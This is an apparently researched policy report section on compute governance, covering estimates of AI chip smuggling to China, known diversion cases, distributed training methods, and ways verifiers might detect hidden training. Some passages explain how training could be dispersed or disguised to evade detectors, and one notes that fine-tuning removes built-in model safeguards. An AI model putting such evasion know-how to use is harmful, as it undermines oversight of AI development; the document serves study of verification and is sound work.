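The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but both rely partly on the same news reports. The first also depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly because studies suggest similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. Before any discount for false allegations,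 282,000 H100e would imply a true total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent.

In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is similar, at 169,000 chips, partly because Epoch AI borrowed their method for counting sellers. The agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

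Nvidia insisted for years that its products had no black market, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that its newest systems were too big to smuggle. If Epoch AI is even roughly right, a black market does exist. Diverted chips are a small share of the world's total, but they are significant for the export controls, whose purpose is to limit China's share. Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee export compliance, as reported in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

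### What exposed the known cases

The largest alleged case became public through an indictment in which American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the chips ended up there.

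One of their arguments is that the buyer had nowhere to put so many servers. This is physical evidence of a kind, but it depends on the sales records, because a small building is suspicious only if its owner is known to have bought 80,000 chips. The US Commerce Department had also blocked shipments to the buyer long before the indictment, so something else must have alerted officials first.

Megaspeed attracted suspicion because its chip imports did not match the number of chips found at its sites. From its founding in 2023 until November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia catalogued servers containing only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. A chip directory should reveal a gap like this one, of about 50,000 chips, but the gap does not show where the missing chips went. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

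The authorities acted slowly. Raj reports in *Explained* that the American investigation began in 2024, and that in May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on November 23, 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, gives the official reason as a "significant risk" that the listed companies are or will become involved in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the listing is not a conviction.

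The evidence is better in a smaller case involving a company called Hao Global, where a plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. Most of the other allegations on Epoch AI's list have not been proved in court.

A few days after the blacklisting, Bloomberg reported on Nvidia hardware at a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed's founder. According to The Straits Times, Bloomberg's reporters had found the hardware in loan documents. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan against its equipment, including a rack whose serial number appeared in the filing. The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a GB300 NVL72, a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sending one to China without an American license has always been illegal.

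According to customs data, a second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The goods were described as storage chassis, but the product code was for computing servers. The price of $264,108 per unit was also far too high for storage equipment and about right for an AI server. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units. This is good evidence that the description was false, though it does not prove which chips were inside.

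The reporters could not find out how the GB300 rack had reached Shanghai. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it or when, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent any hardware to the site. With a full chain of custody, a verifier could have used the serial number to find the last recorded holder.

None of these accounts describes heat, power use or a satellite image first exposing the chips. The chips were found mostly through paperwork and equipment counts, and exposed monitoring software led to another 32. This supports the view that chips are easier to track than buildings are to find, but it is not a fair comparison of the two methods. Investigators have not said what started every case. Cases that leave paperwork are also more likely to become public, so the list provides little evidence about smugglers who kept better control of their documents.

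Searching for buildings also had little chance of finding diverted chips, because Chinese owners did not need to hide the buildings. Local media describe the Shanghai site as designed for up to 800,000 servers. If finished, it would be easy to see in satellite images, but the images would not show whether any of its racks were there illegally. Construction plans were more informative. They specify so much computing capacity for the available power that Chinese chips could hardly meet the target. This suggests that the builders expected to use foreign chips, but not that they had obtained them.

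Inspections by the seller have not been a reliable safeguard either. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, which excludes attempts known to have failed, includes an order of 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff.

### Chips that are already lost

A new chain of custody will not recover chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues consider this serious because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon makes them a tiny share of the total. If 0.1% of 20.2 million H100e were missing, that would be about 20,000 H100e. Together they would need about 14 hours to reach the amount of training compute that the draft treaty bans.

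The draft therefore includes a search for existing chips. Governments would collect several years of sales records, interview technicians and watch the black market, including repair shops. These methods work best when the records identify individual machines. Shanghai Kezhan's filings, for example, list 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips but give no serial numbers, so reporters could not trace them in the same way as the GB300 rack. For chips without usable records, the verifier would still have to look for a small cluster in an ordinary building.

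Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required exporters to get a license to send high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Officials can therefore refuse a sale to a suspicious buyer, but a license alone does not let them track the chip after delivery.

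AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, so the stock of lost chips would shrink if no new ones were added. So far the stock has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 159,000 H100e to China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Epoch is unsure whether the increase will continue, because recent prosecutions have disrupted several large operations and the US has loosened its rules on legal sales to China.

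## Whether large training runs need a single large site

Satellite images and power records can reliably detect large training runs only if such runs need a large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) explains that single data centers appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organizations. Two newer ways of training could weaken this advantage. A big company can join several distant campuses into one cluster, and smaller owners can train a model together over the internet. Training over the internet is the greater threat to physical detection, because the campuses in a joined cluster are still huge and therefore easier to detect.

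### Why training chips sit close together

During pre-training, a cluster usually runs many copies of the same model. Each copy processes its own share of the data and calculates a *gradient*, a list of small corrections, one for each of the model's parameters. The copies then average their gradients so that they all apply the same correction and stay identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the chips update each other like this several times a second. In the standard method, every copy has to finish every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

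Consider a model with 100 billion parameters. If each correction takes 32 bits, one full gradient contains

100 billion × 32 bits = 3.2 trillion bits,

or 400 GB. The table shows how long it takes to send this once. The home speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) and the others from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

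| Link | Speed | Time to send 400 GB |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 external ports of an NVL72 rack | 28.8 terabits per second | 0.1 seconds |
| One data center port | 400 gigabits per second | 8 seconds |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 5 minutes |
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | 15 hours |

A long run repeats the exchange hundreds of thousands of times. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 updates. Sending 400 GB that many times through a single 400-gigabit port would take 22 days, so data centers use many ports in parallel and send data while the chips are computing. Over home connections, training DeepSeek-V3 in the standard way would have taken about 5,000 years.

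Moving data between chips is a constraint even when all the chips are in one building, because the more chips a run uses, the more data has to move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology, a three-month run becomes inefficient above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 900 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Several campuses joined by fiber

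Companies have good reason to split their largest training runs across sites, because few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring data center buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW run would need if spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber.

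Distance is a minor obstacle because a signal crosses the whole network in about 24 milliseconds, while the chips need about five seconds to process each batch of data. Capacity is a bigger obstacle, since neighboring sites would need a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

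So a very large run does not strictly need a single site, but splitting it this way would do little to hide it. The smallest of the 23 sites would have a capacity of 300 MW, about twice that of Eagle Mountain. Building the network would also leave evidence, because it would require burying thousands of kilometers of cable, typically along highways, and getting permits from several states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power, since long links add points of failure and complicate the software.

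### Letting sites work alone

Low-communication training removes the need for special cables. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication". In principle it works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps.
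3. The sites compare their new parameters with the old ones and share the differences.
4. The average difference serves as a correction to the shared model, and every site starts again from the result.

With *M* sites, the average is

(1/*M*) × sum over all sites of (old parameters − new parameters).

If the sites train separately for 500 steps between exchanging updates, they communicate 500 times less than if they exchanged updates after every step. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight groups of chips on C4, a widely used dataset, and the model performed as well as one trained in the standard way.

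The original method sends updates less often but doesn't make them smaller. Sending one update for a 100-billion-parameter model over a home connection would still take 15 hours. Later versions therefore compress the updates, or send them in pieces while the chips keep working. According to Epoch AI, one version that does both needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard training.

These savings make training somewhat less efficient. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift apart while they train separately, and the further they drift, the less useful their average becomes. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* adds that the exchanges still use a lot of bandwidth and are easily disrupted by slow or failed sites.

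Adding sites makes the loss worse. Epoch AI takes its estimate from experiments by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Going from one site to eight was equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run on *N* sites needs

1.5^(log₈ *N*)

times as much compute as a run on one. That is 2.5 times for 100 sites and 6 times for 10,000. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it may be too pessimistic for large models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers report that their version matched standard training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and that it compares better as models grow. However, they used only eight groups of chips, so their result says little about hundreds of sites.

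*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a real run in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard training. Google is interested in the method mainly for its reliability. In another simulation, 1.2 million chips that often failed were split into eight groups, which spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a standard system that could drop broken chips.

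Google's system can combine different generations of chips, so old chips missing from a register could contribute to a run alongside newer ones. It also keeps training when a whole group of chips drops out, so closing one site might not stop the run.

### The largest public runs

Several groups have trained models over the internet and published the results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of March 2026. Participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips each, but they did not need approval to join. At least 70 took part over the whole run, and the system combined updates from up to 20 of them at a time (16.9 on average). A program scored their updates to exclude useless or dishonest ones, and a blockchain coordinated the work.

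A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens*, the word fragments on which the model trains. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table compares it with other models. The last column shows the share of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25 percent.

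| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
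| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, though it scored lower than both on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the most plausible ending for a passage. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and improvements in training data since then may have hidden some of the efficiency lost to the distance between machines.

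Frontier runs use far more compute than Covenant-72B. GPT-4 took about 45 times as much, and Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, took roughly 1,000 times as much, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Covenant-72B is already large enough to matter under a strict treaty. It used 48 times the compute at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, and about half the amount that the treaty would ban.

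Lidin and colleagues report that participants in the run trained for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82 percent.

The 70 seconds of communication per round are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Compression by a factor of 146 shrinks a full update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Uploading that at the stated limit takes over two minutes, and downloading the updates of 16 other participants takes about eight more. Some participants may have had faster connections. But even with ten minutes of communication per round, the chips would have worked about two-thirds of the time, so the general conclusion still holds.

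Covenant-72B is weaker evidence about very large runs. Its twenty participants had eight chips each, and all 160 would fit in one modest room. The run shows that distance is no great obstacle at this scale, but nobody has yet measured the loss from dividing a run among thousands of sites. The organizers also made no attempt to hide the run, since they advertised for participants and recorded their work on a public blockchain.

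Epoch AI found that the compute used in training projects run over the internet had grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organizers would need far more chips than volunteers are likely to provide. At its peak, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulated proteins, could have matched GPT-4's training in about 100 days. A network on the scale of Bitcoin's could go well beyond that. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible but unlikely this decade.

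A government or rich company could buy the chips for a distributed training run instead of having to attract participants as a volunteer project does. Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training runs on dispersed hardware could exceed some regulatory compute thresholds, at a cost that rises with the size of the run.

### What dispersal exposes

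Dispersal makes each site harder to see, but it gives the owner more sites to keep secret. Each one needs a building, electricity, an internet connection and somebody to repair the machines. Total heat does not fall, and it will probably rise because dispersed training is less efficient.

That lost efficiency also makes diverted compute easier to detect. By Epoch AI's rule, a project with 100 sites needs 2.5 times as much compute for the same result, so its owner must obtain 2.5 times as many chips or train for 2.5 times as long. A larger number of missing chips is easier to notice in a register, and a longer run gives investigators more time to find it.

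Better physical detection would also make dispersal harder. If verifiers could find only sites above 100 MW, the owner of a 150 MW cluster could avoid detection by splitting it between two sites. If verifiers could find every site above 10 MW, the owner would need more than 15 sites and about 1.7 times the compute. A method that misses the smallest sites can still be useful, because it forces the owner to run more of them.

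The sites also have to stay in contact. The figures given for Covenant-72B imply that each participant downloaded about 2 TB a day for roughly 80 days. An internet provider could easily notice that much traffic at a private house, though it would be ordinary at a data center. A system like Google's, in which a central server averages the updates, needs less traffic, but it gives investigators a single address that every site contacts.

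Dispersal also makes random inspections more likely to find some of the chips. The United States and Russia used to make 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities. Suppose inspectors could visit 18 of 10,000 candidate buildings. If all the chips are in one building, the inspectors have a 0.2 percent chance of choosing it. If the chips are spread across 100 buildings, the chance of choosing at least one of those buildings is about 17 percent. The inspectors would then have to show that the chips they found belong to a larger network, which may be difficult if so few chips are legal on their own.

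### How strong the countermeasures are

A search for dispersed compute can't rely on finding a large building. Baker and colleagues write that states would have to rule out large, decentralized collections of chips, among other things. Rahman rates six countermeasures on how well they would work against private groups and against states, and on how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
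|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These are one researcher's judgments, not test results, but they are useful for comparison. None of the six is rated above medium against a state.

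A register that tracks most chips is especially effective against dispersed training, which needs more chips than a single cluster. A full chain of custody would strengthen the register. Rahman also discusses chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their license, and chips that can communicate at high speed only with an approved group. Current chips lack these features, and manufacturers could add them to existing hardware only if it already had suitable built-in software. A hidden project could use today's chips until they wear out.

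In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site must hold a complete copy of the model, so the memory of each site's chips limits the model's size. The draft treaty originally defined a cluster by its computing speed and its connections. It counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together on a task. Google's run across four regions used much slower links. The rule about working together would still cover such a run, but an inspector would have to prove that the sites were cooperating.

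MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the institute's amendment to its own draft. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates a smaller cost increase for a smaller run. Both estimates come from simulation and depend on how well models split between sites perform at untested scales. The threshold would affect owners who try to keep to the letter of the rules, but it would not help inspectors find those who ignore the register.

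**Forensic accounting.** Large purchases leave records of invoices, loans and bank transfers, even if the buyer divides them among many companies. Banks already look for customers who split payments to avoid reporting rules, and investigators could look for similar patterns in purchases of chips, servers and electrical equipment. Rahman recommends this method but does not include it in the ratings. Rahman expects large purchases to be easy to detect when the buyer is a private company in a market economy. A government can pay from secret budgets and order its banks not to cooperate, so accounting would be much less effective against a state unless the chips came from abroad.

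**Whistleblowing.** A dispersed project needs more people to install and repair its machines. MIRI expects a frontier-scale project to need tens of thousands of sites that technicians visit regularly, and argues that the project's owner could never be sure that no technician would talk. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well whistleblowing would work, and a technician who knows about only a few machines may not know what they are for. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export controls. Rahman proposes similar rewards for reports of unauthorized training.

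Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see how much data passes between two addresses but not what it contains. Regular bursts of traffic at several sites might support an existing suspicion that they are training a model together, but would be poor evidence on their own. Backups and video services also move large amounts of data, and the operator can choose when to send training updates. Limiting connection speeds would hinder training more reliably than monitoring traffic, but the limits would have to apply to millions of innocent customers.

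MIRI concludes that its combination of measures makes it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. This is less convincing for a state than for a private group, which would need thousands of chips and a large staff in a country whose police want to find it. Rahman gives whistleblowing, one of the main measures, a low rating in the case of a state, and a state that controls its own customs records and internet providers could weaken several of the other measures at once.

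### Which work still needs a large site

Pre-training leading models still needs large sites, though several campuses can share the work. Companies training at this scale have little reason to use thousands of small sites, because they can afford larger, more efficient ones. If a future training method needed much more communication between chips, a single campus might again be the only practical choice.

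Pre-training at the scale of Covenant-72B does not need a large site. Satellite images become a reliable safeguard only at some larger amount of compute, which nobody has determined by experiment. A dispersed run at GPT-4's scale looks technically possible, but it would be a big step up from the public runs and would need far more chips, so chip tracking would be more likely to expose it.

Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse than pre-training. In this later stage, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Different computers can generate the attempts separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a decentralized-training company, used more than 800 nodes this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself. Fine-tuning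 or running an existing model can take even less coordination, and sometimes a single server is enough.

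## What a few diverted servers can do and what traces they leave

By the standards of the leading AI companies, one server can do very little training. Training mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed. Eight H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of that peak do about

8 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

GPT-4 took about 2,600 times as much, and Covenant-72B about 60 times. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited DeepSeek's statement that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. Eight H800s would need about 40 years to supply that much chip time.

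At this rate, the server could pre-train a small model like INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, in a little over seven months. But INTELLECT-1 answered only a third of the MMLU questions correctly, not much better than guessing, and anyone can download a far better model for free. Someone with a diverted server therefore has good reason to start from an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the trained weights.

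### Fine-tuning on eight chips

Full fine-tuning takes about as much compute per token as pre-training, roughly six operations for each parameter. The fraction of the pre-training compute it needs is therefore the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pre-training tokens, which varies a lot from job to job. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B on 2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, a large specialist collection, would take one 20,000th of the pre-training compute, and eight H100s could finish in under four hours. In a month they could process almost 20 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of the original data.

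Memory is often a tighter limit than speed. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store the gradients and some running averages as well as the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model that comes to 1,120 GB, but eight H100s have only 640 GB. A less demanding method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. The original weights then take 140 GB at two bytes each, which leaves plenty of room. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on machines with at most eight chips, although only in short runs to collect measurements.

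Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a specialist task or change how it behaves, but it is unlikely to turn an old model into a leading one. It can also remove some of the developer's safeguards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern models in use, concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards built into the model itself, though controls outside the model may survive.

### Running a large model on one server

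A server can run a model if the weights fit in its memory with some room to spare for the text it is working on. The memory for the weights is

number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. The table compares a server with eight H100s (80 GB each) to one with eight of the later H200s (141 GB each).

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
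|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,342 GB | Too large | Too large |
| 1 | 671 GB | Too large | Fits |
| 0.5 | 336 GB | Fits | Fits |

At one byte per parameter, the model exceeds the H100 server's memory by only 31 GB. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes it fit, with some loss of quality. A newer model with a trillion parameters would then need 500 GB, which also fits.

The best public figure for speed comes from a different machine. According to a listing by Plushcap, the cloud company Lambda reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ran on Nvidia's GH200 chips at 400 tokens per second in total and 10 per second for each query. The listing omits the number of chips, so the result is only a rough guide to the speed of eight H100s.

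A throughput of 400 tokens per second can serve 40 queries at once at 10 tokens per second each, so each answer appears faster than most people read. That is about 35 million tokens a day, which would be enough for a laboratory or a small company, or for 40 copies of the model working around the clock. As Tom's Hardware notes, even a modest number of diverted chips can support research projects and inference.

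One server can run far fewer copies of a model than a large operator can. A campus with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers, which at the same rate of 40 queries per server could answer 500,000 queries at once. A public chatbot with millions of users needs capacity on that scale, as would a research project that relied on thousands of AI agents working in parallel.

The law barely covers this use. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but sets no threshold for inference. Yet a model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and a single server can make 40 attempts at a time. Cloud companies can watch for misuse of the models they host, but they can't monitor a model on someone else's server.

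### Why the electricity meter shows nothing

A 10 kW server accounts for 0.01 percent of the load at a 100 MW site. Electricity companies bill large customers using revenue-grade meters, and the American standard for these, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent. At 100 MW, a meter in the 0.1 percent class could be off by 100 kW, the load of ten such servers, and a meter in the 0.2 percent class could be off by 200 kW, the load of 20.

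This comparison slightly overstates the problem of meter error. If the meter always reads 0.2 percent too high, the error is the same before and after a server disappears, so the 10 kW drop might still show up in its readings. But the site's load varies by much more than 10 kW, because chips start and finish jobs and the cooling plant works harder on warm afternoons. If the total changes by 1 percent from one hour to the next, that is 1 MW, or the load of 100 servers.

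A meter closer to the server does much better.

| Where the meter is | Rated load | Share of one 10 kW server |
|---|---|---|
| Rack with four H100 servers | 41 kW | 25% |
| Hall with 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW | 0.8% |
| Building with 10,000 H100s | 13 MW | 0.08% |
| Whole site | 100 MW | 0.01% |

So anyone who can read the rack's power meter can tell that a server is missing. Usually that is the owner of the data center, who would also notice the empty space. The meter readings help against a thief or a dishonest employee, but an outside verifier would see them only if the owner handed them over, and would have to trust that they were accurate.

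The server uses about 7,200 kWh a month at its new location, roughly as much as eight American homes. A utility could notice that much use in a house but could hardly notice it in an office building.

### A server taken away and a server misused in place

When a server leaves its registered site, the register no longer matches what is in the building, but a single missing server is hard to find by sampling. In a cluster of 12,500 servers, inspectors would have to check 11,875 to have a 95 percent chance of discovering that one is missing. Checking all of them is hardly more work, especially if software can read the chips' identifiers, but then the inspectors need to be sure that the software's output has not been falsified.

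A server that is misused without being moved still matches the records, because it is in the right rack with the right serial number. Its power draw changes only by the difference between what the lawful job and the forbidden job use. To detect the misuse, the verifier has to know who is using the server and for what.

Export controls assume that somebody can find out who is using a chip and for what, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an earlier companion paper, points out that the controls provide no way to verify either after the sale. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls such verification "nearly impossible" once the chips have arrived in China, partly because American exporters cannot guarantee that Chinese cloud companies check their customers. It adds that even with such checks,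 nobody could feasibly monitor what the chips do.

Current hardware does little to help detect diverted compute. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains that commercial AI chips, including the H100, keep no tamper-evident record of their use, and that the manufacturer can no longer monitor a chip after shipping it.

### What a chip's own readings reveal

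Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide. They recorded these readings, which include power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use, once a second. The readings contain nothing about the model's weights or data, so a company could share them without revealing its work.

The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, scientific calculations, video processing and idle chips. The researchers then taught a program called a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to separate training from everything else.

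Training should be recognizable because it uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Inference only runs data forward through the model, while training also runs a backward pass to calculate corrections to the model's weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the program in response. They tested it on kinds of disguise that they had left out of its training data.

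| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Training against all other work | 98.2% |
| New disguises, training on several chips | 99.6–100% |
| New disguises, training on one chip | 93.8% on average |
| New disguises designed with knowledge of the program | 43–87% |

The several-chip tests ran on machines with up to eight chips, so the best results apply to the server this section is about. Traffic between the chips gives the program more evidence. Training on a single chip is harder to recognize but achieves less. The last row describes an opponent who has seen how the program works, which Rahman and Tajdari treat as a disaster scenario.

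False alarms are a bigger practical problem than these percentages suggest. The paper reports that the program wrongly labels other work as training 3.06 percent of the time. If that rate held for each server in a cluster of 12,500 where only one was training, a single round of checks would produce one correct alarm and about 380 false ones. The rate at a real site could be much lower, because the paper also reports perfect accuracy on undisguised work from chips the program has already learned about. An operator could also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training. Only a trial in a working data center would establish the false alarm rate there, and these tests amounted to about 117 hours of chip time.

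The results also depend entirely on honest readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud customer, who rents the chips, and an operator, who controls them. A cloud company can read its own hardware, so it could use the method on customers today. To use it on an operator, a regulator would need chips that add protected readings, a signed channel for sending them, and a way to confirm that the monitoring program is genuine. These features would take years to become common. Ansari's hardware paper cites an estimate that a related technology, on-chip meters that count operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

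With trusted monitoring in place, a stolen server would be easy to notice because its reports would stop. The verifier would have to distinguish thefts from ordinary breakdowns, which are frequent in large clusters. The system would not cover chips that had already been smuggled or any chip made before it existed.

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that does not rely on the chip's own reports. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. The researchers describe their measurements as rough indicators rather than proof. A late answer shows that the chip is busy but not what it is doing, and the test works only if the owner lets the chip take part.

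Neither approach does much to detect prohibited inference. Rahman and Tajdari's program treats inference as permitted work, in line with proposals that restrict only training. Under export rules that bar the user altogether, running a finished model on a diverted server is a violation, but the server's readings would look the same as those of a lawful server doing the same job.

### Monitoring software left open to the internet

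A chip's readings sometimes reach outsiders by accident. On October 22, 2026, the Israeli security company Lava reported 32 Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The United States strictly controls shipments of these chips to China. Lava found them through DCGM Exporter, a monitoring tool whose output anyone could read without a password. The output included each chip's exact model and a unique identifier.

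According to Thoughtworks' *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* (2025), this tool reports how busy each chip is, along with its temperature, power draw and memory errors. Owners run it to help engineers find slow machines quickly, because a single one can reduce the whole group's output by more than 10 percent in a long training job.

Thirty-two chips would fill only four servers, far too few for satellites or power records to reveal, but they are a useful amount of compute. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that a B300 has 50 percent more memory than a B200, which gives it 288 GB. Eight B300s could hold DeepSeek-V3 at two bytes per parameter with more than 900 GB to spare.

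Lava cautioned that locating a chip by its internet address "is not definitive", because the traffic may pass through China while the hardware is somewhere else. It also said that the finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred". The headline in Tom's Hardware goes further and places illegal chips inside China Telecom's network. The link to China Telecom comes from a report in The Information, and Lava's own post does not name the carrier.

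The 32 chips were among 4,724 Nvidia chips at addresses that appeared to be Chinese. Of these, 374 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and about 86 percent of those were in groups of eight, as expected of AI servers. Another 1,156 were RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have been under American export restrictions since 2023.

Nvidia did not dispute the finding but called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" next to China's domestic compute, and said recent court cases showed diversion of less than half a percent. Court cases include only smuggling that has been caught and prosecuted. Epoch AI's median estimate, which allows for the rest, is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total compute.

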